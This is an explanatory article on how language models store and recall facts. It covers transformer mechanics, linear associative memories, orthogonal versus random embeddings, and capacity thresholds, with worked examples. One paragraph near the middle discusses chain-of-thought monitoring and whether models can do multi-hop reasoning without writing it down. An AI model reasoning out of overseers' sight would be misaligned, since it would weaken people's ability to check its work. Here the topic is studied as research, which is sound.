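# How language models recall facts from their weights and from the prompt: associative memory and the role of embeddings

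## Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behaviour. The weights normally stay fixed after training, while the prompt, the text the model receives with a request, changes each time. The answer to a factual question can come from either the weights or the prompt.

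Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 married couples, gave one partner in each a birthplace, and trained existing models on these facts. One of the invented people, Hay, was born in a city called Showing. A model with this extra training can answer "Showing" when the prompt contains only the question "Where was Hay born?" A model without it can only guess from the question alone, but it will also answer "Showing" if the prompt reads "Hay was born in Showing. Where was Hay born?"

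In *recall from weights* (or parametric recall), a model answers using a fact that training stored in its parameters and that is absent from the prompt. In *retrieval from the prompt* (or in-context retrieval), it answers using a fact in its current input.

A *fact* here is a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (Hay, birthplace, Showing) or (France, capital, Paris). In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) treat factual recall as a mapping from the subject and relation to the attribute, so that (George Washington, birth year) maps to 1732. This format suits relations with a single right answer but fits badly when there are many, as with the cities of France. Most of the theory uses it anyway because it makes facts easy to count.

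### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in a way that makes it easy to follow a piece of information through the network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the same description. The version below leaves out some rescaling steps.

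A tokenizer first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Balesni and colleagues picked names that are single tokens for the model Llama 3, so "Hay" and "Showing" are one token each. Every token $t$ in the vocabulary has an *embedding* $e_t$, a vector of $d$ numbers that the model looks up in a table. The size $d$ may be in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones.

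Each position in the text has a running vector $x_i$, which starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Elhage and colleagues call it the residual stream. Each layer of the network computes updates from the running vectors and adds them back in. There are two kinds of update.

*Attention* moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and one head makes the update

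$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The numbers $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. They set how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and the head computes them by comparing $x_i$ with $x_j$ through another learned matrix. $W_{OV}$ turns the vector at the source into the vector that arrives at the destination. The sum runs only over $j \le i$, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

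The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, also feed-forward network) transforms one position at a time:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + V^{\top} \sigma(W x_i).$$

The matrices $W$ and $V$ each have $m$ rows of $d$ numbers, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied separately to each of the $m$ intermediate values, for instance by setting negative ones to zero. This can be read as a list of $m$ rules, where rule $k$ adds row $k$ of $V$ to the extent that the running vector matches row $k$ of $W$. An MLP at the position of "Hay" can add something about Hay, but it can use information from other positions only if attention has already brought it in.

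After the last layer the model turns the final position's running vector $x$ into a prediction. Every token $y$ has an *unembedding* $u_y$, again a vector of $d$ numbers, and its score is the dot product $u_y^{\top} x$. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities,

$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(u_y^{\top} x)}{\sum_z \exp(u_z^{\top} x)},$$

and the token with the highest score is the model's best guess. Because $x$ is a sum of everything that the layers have added, the score of "Showing" is also a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP and the original embedding. Researchers can therefore ask how much a particular head contributed directly to a particular answer.

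All these numbers come from training. The model receives a text, predicts each next token from the tokens before it, and incurs a loss of $-\log p$ for the token that really came next. Gradient descent then changes every parameter $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},$$

with $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $\eta$ a small step size. When "Hay was born in Showing" comes up in the training text, the update raises the probability of "Showing" after "Hay was born in". Nothing in the procedure reserves a place for the fact. The change can go into the attention matrices, the MLPs, the embeddings or the unembeddings, and usually goes into several of them at once.

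### Two routes to the same answer

The bare question does not contain the token "Showing", so whatever moves the final running vector towards $u_{\text{Showing}}$ and away from every other city must come from parameters that changed when the model was trained on this fact. A thousand people with a thousand birthplaces need a thousand such changes, which is why storage space matters for recall from weights.

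When the prompt states the fact, the embedding of "Showing" enters the computation directly. Attention only has to find the position where the text gives Hay's birthplace and carry the city's identity to the end of the prompt. The weights used for this are general-purpose, since the same matching and copying works for any name and any city, including names that never occurred in training. The fact itself is stored in the vectors that the model computes while processing the prompt, so it is no longer available if the next prompt omits the sentence. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls this activation memory, meaning that the model keeps vectors from earlier tokens available for later ones without changing any parameters.

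Experiments on trained models support a division between attention for facts in the prompt and MLPs for facts in the weights, but only as a tendency. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts behind each kind of answer in three fairly small models, Vicuna-7B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B. They paired factual questions with short passages in which they had changed the answer. To get cases where the model answered from the passage, they used a plausible substitute, such as placing the Space Needle in New York. For cases where it answered from its weights, they used a meaningless one, such as a dash in place of "Seattle". They then replaced the output of chosen parts with the output from a run on scrambled text and measured the answer's probability. For answers from the passage, replacing about ten attention heads brought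 the average probability below 5%. Answers from the weights depended on more than thirty heads, and on the MLPs in all three models. The two sets of parts overlapped little, though in Llama-3-8B a single MLP layer also had a large effect on answers from the passage.

A stronger test is to disable one route and check whether the other still works. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, ranked heads by how strongly each raised the score of the correct answer when drawing on the sentence that contained the information. They then disabled the top 50 by replacing the signal that steers each head's attention with an average one. In Qwen3-8B, the score for answering questions about a long text fell from 0.401 to zero, while disabling randomly chosen heads had little effect. Recall from the weights and simple arithmetic both stayed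 near their normal levels. The pattern held across six models from three families. The experiment shows that models can recall well-known facts without these heads, but it is weaker evidence about obscure facts because the recall questions were easy (which country Paris belongs to, who the mother of Jesus was).

Researchers are less certain where recall from weights happens. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), it depends mainly on MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and the LLaMA models, but on early attention layers in the Qwen models. The Qwen result can be consistent with that of Gema and colleagues, who found retrieval heads mostly in the late layers of the Qwen3 family. Attention layers have their own weight matrices, which can store facts as well as move them.

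The weights and the prompt can supply different answers. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that state a falsehood, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital. Larger models gave the answer from their weights more often. The wording of the question also had a large effect. In Qwen3-14B, switching from a question-and-answer format to a sentence that begins "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers from the weights by up to 95 percentage points. A model may also repeat the falsehood because it can't recall the correct answer. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models didn't correctly name the author of any of the books tested, even when the prompt contained no false statement.

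### Hops, bridge entities and chain of thought

The fictional data also include the sentence "Russ is married to Hay." Together with "Hay was born in Showing," it forms a chain of two triples, (Russ, spouse, Hay) and (Hay, birthplace, Showing).

A *hop* is one lookup in such a chain. "Who is Russ married to?" takes one hop. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" takes two, from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing. The two-hop question doesn't name Hay, who is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. An unstated middle item like this is called the *bridge entity*.

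A model can answer the question directly or write out intermediate steps first, a *chain of thought*. If it produces "Showing" at once, both lookups have to happen inside the network before the first word of the answer. If it first writes that Russ is married to Hay, the token "Hay" becomes part of its input and has an embedding at the bottom of the network like any other token. The bridge entity, which the model recalled from its weights, is now in the prompt, so the model only has to answer an ordinary one-hop question to add that Hay was born in Showing.

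*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning before the answer also helps with single-hop questions, which can't be broken into parts, so breaking up questions can't be the whole benefit. Reasoning brought out correct answers that the models otherwise almost never gave. But when the reasoning included made-up facts, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

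### Two questions, and why they matter

Researchers study the form in which a language model's weights store facts. They also study what a model can do with a fact in its weights but not with the same fact in its prompt, and vice versa.

Theorists usually start by treating stored facts as a lookup table of separate associations, written into a weight matrix. In a rival picture, from work in 2025 and 2026, much of the knowledge is in the embeddings, whose arrangement can reflect relations between items that never occurred together in training. The choice between these pictures bears on the second question. With a table that returns "Showing" for "Hay", there is no obvious way to get from "Showing" back to "Hay", or from "Russ" to "Showing" in one step. An arrangement of embeddings that reflects the whole network of facts might allow both.

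How a model stores facts matters when someone wants to change or remove them. Facts go out of date. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, an example Fouilhé and colleagues use to show why people put new facts into the prompt. Their results on wording suggest that this is not a dependable substitute for correcting the weights. If each fact has its own entry in the weights, an editor can change Hay's birthplace without affecting other facts, but if many facts share the same embeddings, changing one may alter others. And if a model has separately memorised that Russ's spouse comes from Showing, correcting the fact about Hay will not change that answer.

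A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to tell these cases apart using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply the missing item after reading the original passage up to that point (or answer a question in its place), and as recalled only if the model usually got four questions right, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. The test sets a low bar for storage, since the passage, typically a hundred words, supplies plenty of cues. It sets a high bar for recall, since failing one reversed question is enough to fail the fact. A milder standard would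 shrink the gap, but the gap is large enough that more training text alone looks like the wrong remedy for many factual errors. Reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

Finally, the difference between facts in the weights and facts in the prompt matters for oversight. People can check what an AI system is doing by reading its chain of thought, and this check is most useful if the system cannot do the same reasoning without writing it down. Balesni and colleagues chose two-hop questions as a test case for this reason. Their models failed to combine two invented facts learned in separate documents unless they wrote out the steps, but sometimes succeeded without doing so when both facts were in the prompt or when one came from the model's original training. Newer models can answer some questions of three or more hops without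 writing any steps.

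## Storing facts in one matrix

The simplest model of recall from weights is a single matrix, called a *linear associative memory*. It is associative because it returns the item paired with its input, and linear because a lookup is one matrix multiplication. Suppose for now that there is only one relation, such as "capital", so that a fact pairs a subject $x$ with its answer $f^*(x)$.

Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, give each of $N$ subjects an embedding $e_x$ and each possible answer an unembedding $u_y$. All of these are vectors of $d$ numbers that stay fixed. In its plainest version, the matrix has $d$ rows and $d$ columns and is a sum with one term per fact:

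$$W = \sum_{x=1}^{N} u_{f^*(x)}\, e_x^{\top}.$$

Each term is an *outer product*, a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of $u$ times the $j$-th number of $e$. To look up a subject, multiply $W$ by its embedding, score every answer against the result, and take the answer with the highest score:

$$\hat f(x) = \arg\max_y \; u_y^{\top} W e_x .$$

Expanding the product shows why this works:

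$$W e_x = \|e_x\|^2\, u_{f^*(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'}^{\top} e_x)\, u_{f^*(x')} .$$

The first part points in the direction of the right answer's embedding, $u_{f^*(x)}$. The rest comes from the other facts, each weighted by how much its subject's embedding overlaps with $e_x$. If the subject embeddings are orthogonal, those overlaps are zero, and if they also have length one, the lookup returns exactly $u_{f^*(x)}$. If they overlap, the other facts add interference, which limits how many facts the matrix can hold.

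### Two capitals in two dimensions

Take $d = 2$ and two facts, that the capital of France is Paris and the capital of Japan is Tokyo. Let the vectors be

$$e_{\text{France}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix},\quad e_{\text{Japan}} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix},\quad u_{\text{Paris}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix},\quad u_{\text{Tokyo}} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

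All four have length one. The two countries are orthogonal, since $-0.48 + 0.48 = 0$, and so are the two capitals. The matrix is the sum of two outer products, one for France and one for Japan:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.48 & 0.64 \\ 0.36 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.48 & -0.36 \\ -0.64 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.96 & 0.28 \\ -0.28 & 0.96 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Looking up France gives

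$$W e_{\text{France}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.576 + 0.224 \\ -0.168 + 0.768 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is $u_{\text{Paris}}$. Paris scores $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$ and Tokyo scores $-0.48 + 0.48 = 0$. Looking up Japan gives $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$, so Tokyo scores 1 and Paris 0.

Every entry of $W$ mixes both facts (the 0.96 in the top left is 0.48 from each), so no single entry stores the capital of France. We can still change that fact alone. Adding $(u_{\text{Tokyo}} - u_{\text{Paris}})\, e_{\text{France}}^{\top}$ makes the matrix return Tokyo for France, and the lookup for Japan stays the same because $e_{\text{France}}^{\top} e_{\text{Japan}} = 0$. With a third country, the facts could not all be changed independently this way, because a plane has room for only two mutually orthogonal directions.

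### Training finds the matrix quickly

Anyone who knows the facts can write this matrix down, but a model has to reach it by gradient descent. Nichani and colleagues point out that a single step is enough if the loss is the *correlation loss*,

$$\mathcal{L}(W) = -\sum_x u_{f^*(x)}^{\top} W e_x ,$$

which falls as the scores of the right answers rise and takes no account of the wrong ones. Written out, the score of one answer is $\sum_{ij} u_i W_{ij} e_j$, so its derivative with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $u_i e_j$. That is the corresponding entry of the outer product. A step of size $\eta$ from $W = 0$ therefore gives

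$$W = -\eta \nabla \mathcal{L} = \eta \sum_x u_{f^*(x)}\, e_x^{\top} .$$

The factor $\eta$ multiplies all scores equally and doesn't affect which one is highest.

Language models train on $-\log p$ instead, where the wrong answers matter too. For one fact with answer $y$, Cabannes and colleagues derive the gradient

$$\nabla_W \ell = -\bigl(1 - p(y \mid x)\bigr)\,(u_y - \varepsilon)\, e_x^{\top},$$

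where $\varepsilon$ is the average unembedding of the other answers, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives them. Each update is again an outer product with $e_x$. It raises the right answer, lowers its competitors, and shrinks as $p(y \mid x)$ approaches one. In the example with two capitals, $W = 0$ gives each capital a probability of 50%. One step of size 1 on both facts raises the right answer to 73%, and a second step raises it to 82%.

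Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, prove the general statement. If the embeddings and unembeddings stay fixed, gradient descent on this loss from a starting matrix $W_0$ can only produce matrices of the form

$$W = \alpha_0 W_0 + \sum_{x,y} \alpha_{xy}\, u_y e_x^{\top} .$$

Training only chooses the coefficients. The loss is also convex in $W$, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The coefficients still depend on the data. According to Cabannes and colleagues, one step on a large batch weights each fact by how often it occurs, so rare facts get small coefficients and interference affects them first.

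There is some evidence that the same thing happens in networks with more parts. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained small models to memorise tiny graphs and found that wide models had formed a lookup table after two steps. They attribute the speed to the near-orthogonal random embeddings that tokens start with, an advantage that inputs in ordinary classification tasks may not have. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found that fully trained matrices store more facts than the plain sum of outer products, because they raise the score of each right answer just above those of its strongest competitors.

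### What makes the store local

Noroozizadeh and colleagues treat a set of facts as a graph whose nodes are items and whose edges join pairs that form a fact in the training data. By their definition, a model has memorised the graph associatively if its score for $y$ given $x$ is high only when an edge joins $x$ and $y$. In the simplest case the score is $u_y^{\top} W e_x$, where $W$ is the sum of outer products over all edges. They use the same vector for an item as input and as output, but this makes no difference here. The embeddings are arbitrary keys and contain no information about which items are related.

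The definition sets no number for "high", but with orthogonal embeddings of length one it needs none, since stored pairs score 1 and all others 0. The condition on the embeddings is easy to check in the example. The same four vectors can also store the false facts that the capital of France is Tokyo and the capital of Japan is Paris. Only the matrix changes, to

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

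Someone who saw the four vectors without $W$ could not tell which pair of facts the model had learned.

This is the sense in which the matrix is a lookup table. Make a table $A$ with a row for each answer and a column for each subject, and put a 1 wherever the two form a fact and a 0 elsewhere. In graph theory, $A$ is an adjacency matrix. If the columns of $E$ are the embeddings and the columns of $U$ the unembeddings, then

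$$W = U A E^{\top} \qquad \text{and, for orthonormal vectors,} \qquad U^{\top} W E = A .$$

When there are as many subjects and answers as dimensions, $U$ and $E$ are rotations (or reflections), so $W$ is the table of facts in different coordinates. The ones in $A$ are on the diagonal for the true capitals and off the diagonal for the swapped capitals.

A table like this returns only the links stored in it. If it stores only the links from "Russ" to "Hay" and from "Hay" to "Showing", the score of "Showing" for the input "Russ" is exactly zero, and so is the score of "Hay" for the input "Showing". The transpose $W^{\top}$ would map "Showing" back to "Hay", but an ordinary lookup doesn't use the transpose.

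### Fifty years of matrix memories

The sum of outer products is much older than language models. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, wrote it as $M = c \sum_p x^{(p)} q^{(p)\top}$, where $q$ is a key, $x$ is its associated data and $c$ is a constant. He built on Karl Steinbuch's "Lernmatrix", an earlier associative memory made of switches. Kohonen showed that recall is perfect when the keys are orthogonal and of equal length, and he called interference between keys "crosstalk". Much of the paper deals with the concern that the matrix might grow too large to build. Kohonen proposed using a random sample of its entries, which would work with some added noise. He also described a version for classification that has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output, which is the highest-score rule.

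Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, derived the same matrix from a model of the brain. In the model, one group of neurons projects to another, and each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities of the two neurons it joins. Together, these changes add an outer product to the matrix of connection strengths. Each change depends only on those two neurons and not on the rest of the network, which made the rule biologically plausible. Theorists now often call it the Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb.

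Ten years later, in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) used a similar matrix to complete patterns. A pattern in his network is a setting of $d$ neurons, each on or off. For every stored pattern, the connection between two neurons goes up by one if they are in the same state and down by one if they differ. The network starts from a damaged or partial pattern, and its neurons switch on or off one at a time according to their total input until nothing changes. Hopfield gives the example of a reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier, which an ideal memory would restore in full from "& Wannier, (1941)". In his simulations the network could hold about $0.15d$ patterns. In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) calculated a limit of $0.138d$,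 at which about 1.5% of the neurons in a recalled pattern are wrong.

A Hopfield network completes patterns, while the matrix of capitals maps one item to another. The network's connections are symmetric and any sufficiently large part of a pattern can serve as the cue, so a reference's author names might bring back its year, or the year might bring back the names. The matrix runs only from countries to capitals. A Hopfield network also has to restore nearly all $d$ components of the pattern, while a lookup only has to rank the right answer first in a fixed list. This is one reason a matrix can hold far more than $0.14d$ facts. Work on factual recall, including that of Giorlandino and colleagues, follows Kohonen and Anderson in mapping one item to another.

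Hopfield objected that when the input to an older linear memory is a mixture, such as 0.6 of one stimulus and 0.4 of another, the output is the same mixture of the two responses, which is generally meaningless. The highest-score rule avoids this problem by selecting a single response. If the input is 0.6 of France and 0.4 of Japan, Paris scores 0.6 and Tokyo scores 0.4, so the answer is Paris.

Researchers applied the idea to trained networks before they used it in theories of language models. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) treats a layer of an image generator as an associative memory. Bietti and colleagues then applied the idea to the matrices of a two-layer transformer. Their model learned which character tends to follow which in Shakespeare, as well as pairs that changed from one text to the next. They kept the embeddings and several other matrices at their random starting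 values and worked out by hand which sums of outer products would solve the task. Training produced matrices close to this design, including attention matrices that associated the query at one position with the content of another. Cabannes and colleagues reduced the problem to one matrix, and most later theory uses this version.

### What the model assumes

Counting an answer as correct when it has the highest score is a generous standard. If the right answer scores 1 and 49,999 other tokens score 0, the lookup succeeds, but the softmax gives the right answer a probability of only about 0.005%. Multiplying $W$ by 20 raises that to 99.99% without changing the ranking. The standard is reasonable for testing whether a matrix contains a fact, but it is a weaker guide to how often a model that samples its words would state that fact.

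The theory also gives every entity a single token, and often every question a single vector. For example, *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) has one embedding for each pair of subject and relation, such as thulium and its boiling point. A real transformer has to assemble that vector from separate tokens. The easiest way is to add their embeddings, but Bietti and colleagues note that this is a problem for a linear store, because $W(e_s + e_r)$ equals $W e_s + W e_r$, which contains nothing specific to the combination of subject and relation.

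Suppose Anna was born in Rome and lives in Oslo, while Ben was born in Oslo and lives in Rome. With summed embeddings, Rome's score minus Oslo's is a contribution from the person plus a contribution from the relation. The sum of this difference over the two questions whose answer is Rome includes each person and each relation once. The sum over the two questions whose answer is Oslo includes the same contributions, so the two sums are equal. Answering all four questions correctly would require the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, so no matrix can do it. Storing facts like these requires either a separate vector for each person-relation pair or a nonlinear layer such as an MLP.

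In the model, facts are independent of each other, as if each answer were chosen at random. This is nearly true of the capitals of countries. Noroozizadeh and colleagues, who argue for the rival view that knowledge is in the embeddings, agree that the lookup table is enough to explain how transformers behave on disjoint facts. They dispute that explanation for facts that share items, such as the links in a family tree or a rail network.

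The most contentious assumption is that the embeddings stay fixed. Bietti and colleagues adopted it partly to avoid the complicated dynamics of learning representations. Nichani and colleagues argue that the whole network uses the embedding of "France", including the parts that deal with grammar, geography or football, so the embeddings can't be rearranged to suit one matrix, such as the one that stores capitals, and may as well be treated as given. This is a good argument against embeddings that fit one relation perfectly, but a much weaker one for random embeddings, because training does change them, and all the parts that use "France" jointly influence the result. If those parts draw on related facts, the embeddings could come to reflect what the facts have in common. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether non-random embeddings could store facts more efficiently.

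## Orthogonal and random embeddings: interference and capacity

A space of $d$ dimensions can have at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions. If the subjects' embeddings have to be orthogonal, a matrix can therefore store at most $d$ facts, even though it contains $d^2$ numbers. For $d = 1{,}000$, that means at most 1,000 facts in a million numbers.

Random embeddings avoid this limit because we can draw as many random vectors as we like. When $d$ is large, any two of them are likely to be nearly orthogonal, with a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size (0.03 for $d = 1{,}000$). These small overlaps add interference, but a lookup can tolerate some of it if it only has to rank the right answer first. The maximum number of facts is then about $d^2$ divided by a logarithm, or roughly 46,500 for $d = 1{,}000$.

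### Three and four facts in a plane

Two dimensions are enough to show that overlapping vectors can store more than $d$ facts, and also how they can fail.

Take three vectors of length one at 120 degrees to each other, and use them both as the embeddings of three subjects and as the unembeddings of three answers. Any two of them have a dot product of $-1/2$, and all three add up to zero. Now pick any one-to-one assignment of answers to subjects and form the usual sum of outer products. Looking up a subject $x$ gives its own answer's vector minus half of each of the other two, $u_y$ and $u_z$:

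$$W e_x = u_{f^*(x)} - \tfrac12 (u_y + u_z) = \tfrac32\, u_{f^*(x)} .$$

The last step uses $u_y + u_z = -u_{f^*(x)}$. The right answer scores 1.5 and the wrong ones $-0.75$, so all six possible assignments work, and the interference helps in this arrangement.

Four vectors spaced at right angles in a plane cannot store every set of facts. If the vectors are east, north, west and south, one set that fails maps east to north, north to east, and west and south to themselves. The sum of outer products leaves every lookup in a tie. No other matrix gets all four lookups right, because a linear map sends opposite inputs to opposite outputs. If the output for east is closest to north, the output for west is closest to south, but it should be closest to west.

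We will later need the same argument in terms of scores. North has to outscore east when the subject is east, and west has to outscore south when the subject is west. Since $u_{\text{north}} - u_{\text{east}}$ and $u_{\text{west}} - u_{\text{south}}$ are both $(-1, 1)$, the first margin is $(-1,1) \cdot W e_{\text{east}}$. The second is the negative of the first because $e_{\text{west}} = -e_{\text{east}}$, so they can't both be positive. Of the 24 one-to-one assignments, only the 8 that keep opposite vectors opposite are possible.

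### Signal and interference

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are hardly ever close to opposite. The trouble there comes from the accumulation of many small overlaps. Suppose that the embeddings and unembeddings are independent random vectors of length one, and that each of $N$ subjects has its own answer. With the plain sum of outer products, the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is

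$$u_y^{\top} W e_x = \sum_{x'} \bigl(u_y^{\top} u_{f^*(x')}\bigr)\bigl(e_{x'}^{\top} e_x\bigr),$$

with one term for every stored fact.

If $y$ is the right answer, the term for $x$ itself equals 1. This is the signal. Each of the other $N-1$ terms is a product of two random dot products, so it has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d} \times 1/\sqrt{d} = 1/d$ and is as likely to be negative as positive. A sum of $N$ such terms mostly cancels and grows only like $\sqrt{N}$, which makes the interference about $\sqrt{N}/d$. A wrong answer has interference of the same size but no signal. (Two of its terms are larger, about $1/\sqrt{d}$, but they hardly matter once $N$ is much bigger than $d$.)

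Interference therefore stays below the signal on average as long as $N$ is below $d^2$, which is where the $d^2$ capacity comes from. But a few facts whose embeddings happen to overlap can cause errors at much smaller $N$. Cabannes and colleagues sketch such a case with three facts. Suppose the first subject's embedding has a dot product of 0.7 with each of the other two, the second and third answers also have a dot product of 0.7 with each other, and the first answer is orthogonal to both. In a lookup of the first subject, the right answer scores 1. The second answer scores 0.7 from its own fact and 0.49 from the third, for a total of 1.19, so the lookup returns the wrong answer.

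The logarithm comes from the number of competitors. The right answer has to beat all $N-1$ wrong ones, so the strongest of them is the one that counts. The scores of wrong answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}/d$, and the largest of $N$ independent draws from a bell curve is about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. The right answer usually wins if

$$\sqrt{2 \ln N}\;\frac{\sqrt{N}}{d} < 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{N \ln N}{d^2} < \frac12 .$$

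With $d = 1{,}000$ and 46,500 facts, the standard deviation is 0.216. The strongest of 46,500 competitors is about 4.64 standard deviations above zero, or 1.00, which is equal to the signal.

No design can remove the logarithm entirely, because a fact contains more information when there are more possible answers. Nichani and colleagues prove that storing $N$ facts, each with an answer picked at random from $M$ possibilities, takes at least $N \log_2 M$ bits. Specifying one of 46,500 answers takes about 15.5 bits. At the limit above, the matrix has 21.5 numbers for each fact, so it stores about 0.7 bits per number, compared with about 0.01 for the matrix with orthogonal embeddings.

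### The sharp threshold

This estimate is for a typical fact. For the plain sum of outer products to recall every fact correctly, $N$ must be well below the estimate, because the scores of right answers also vary. They are centred on 1 with the same standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}/d$, so the lowest of the $N$ scores is about $1 - \sqrt{2 \ln N}\,\sqrt{N}/d$. Its strongest competitor scores about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}\,\sqrt{N}/d$. The two scores are equal, at one half, when $N \ln N / d^2 = 1/8$, which gives about 13,200 facts for $d = 1{,}000$.

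Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that the plain sum succeeds below this limit, improving on an earlier guarantee by Nichani and colleagues that required $d^2$ to exceed a multiple of $N (\ln N)^4$. They also prove a sharp threshold for matrices in general. As $d$ and $N$ grow, some matrix almost certainly returns all the right answers if $N \ln N / d^2$ stays below $1/2$, and almost certainly none does if the ratio stays above $1/2$. The best matrix therefore reaches the limit that the simple estimate gives for a typical fact. Giorlandino and colleagues had independently found the same value by a different method.

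Barnfield and colleagues prove that a matrix exists below the threshold by splitting the coordinates into a main block and a reserve. The main block holds the plain sum of outer products for all facts, which gets most of them right by a comfortable margin. The reserve holds extra outer products only for the facts that fail or barely succeed, each weighted by how far the fact falls short. Because there are few of these extra terms, they interfere little with one another or with anything else. The construction is more useful for the proof than in practice, because the reserve's share of the coordinates shrinks extremely slowly as $d$ grows. For 46,500 facts, the formula would still set aside about three quarters of the coordinates.

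To prove the other direction, Barnfield and colleagues generalise the argument about east and west. For a right answer to beat a wrong one, some linear function of $W$ must be positive. If a weighted sum of these functions, with positive weights, is zero for every $W$, they cannot all be positive at once. In the plane, two requirements were enough to produce a contradiction. Above the threshold, the roughly $N^2$ requirements almost certainly contain a contradiction of this kind.

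Trained matrices do not split their coordinates, but below the threshold they also eliminate the cases where a wrong answer outscores the right one, by raising each right answer's score just above those of its strongest competitors. In the experiments of Giorlandino and colleagues, the wrong answers' scores still followed a bell curve, so training had not pushed them down. The plain sum scores many right answers higher than necessary and a few too low. Training evens out these scores, and the matrix can store about three and a half times as many facts as the plain sum at $d = 1{,}000$.

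### The decoupled model

The exact limit is hard to calculate because all subjects share one list of answers. The vector for Tokyo is the right answer for Japan and a wrong answer for every other country, so the requirements for different countries depend on each other. Giorlandino and colleagues avoided this dependence with a *decoupled* model, which gives each subject its own list of $N$ random answer vectors. Japan's answer must still score higher than $N-1$ wrong ones, but no other country uses the same list.

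A matrix chosen independently of the facts ranks any given right answer first with probability $1/N$, and all $N$ of them with probability $N^{-N} = e^{-N \ln N}$. A matrix has $d^2$ adjustable numbers to fit to the facts, so capacity depends on how $N \ln N$ compares with $d^2$. To find the exact limit on the ratio $N \ln N / d^2$, Giorlandino and colleagues used the replica method from statistical physics to calculate what fraction of all matrices meets every requirement. This fraction collapses as the ratio approaches $1/2$.

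The replica result alone would be weak evidence, because the replica method is not rigorous and the decoupled model is not the original problem. Giorlandino and colleagues later proved the threshold for the decoupled model. Together with the proof by Barnfield and colleagues, this shows that the two problems have the same limit. At every dimension tested in simulations, accuracy fell at the same point in both problems, and the trained matrices had similar scores.

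The decoupled model also gives results for matrices of limited rank, $W = QR^{\top}$, where $Q$ and $R$ each have $d$ rows and $m$ columns. Two linear layers with $m$ units between them produce such a matrix. It can act on only $m$ independent directions, so it should store less. The singular values of a matrix are the amounts by which it stretches space in different directions. The threshold is half the share of a random matrix's total squared singular values that comes from the $m$ largest. Giorlandino and colleagues report thresholds of about 0.31 when $m$ is a quarter of $d$ and 0.46 when it is half, although their formula gives a value closer to 0.45 for the second. Halving the rank lowers the threshold only slightly because the smaller singular values contribute little. For the original problem, they prove that matrices can reach these thresholds, but not that none can exceed them.

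For $d = 1{,}000$, the limits compare as follows.

| Embeddings and matrix | Limit | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $N \le d$ | 1,000 |
| Random, plain sum of outer products | $N \ln N / d^2 = 1/8$ | about 13,200 |
| Random, best matrix of rank 250 | $N \ln N / d^2 \approx 0.31$ | about 30,000 |
| Random, best matrix | $N \ln N / d^2 = 1/2$ | about 46,500 |

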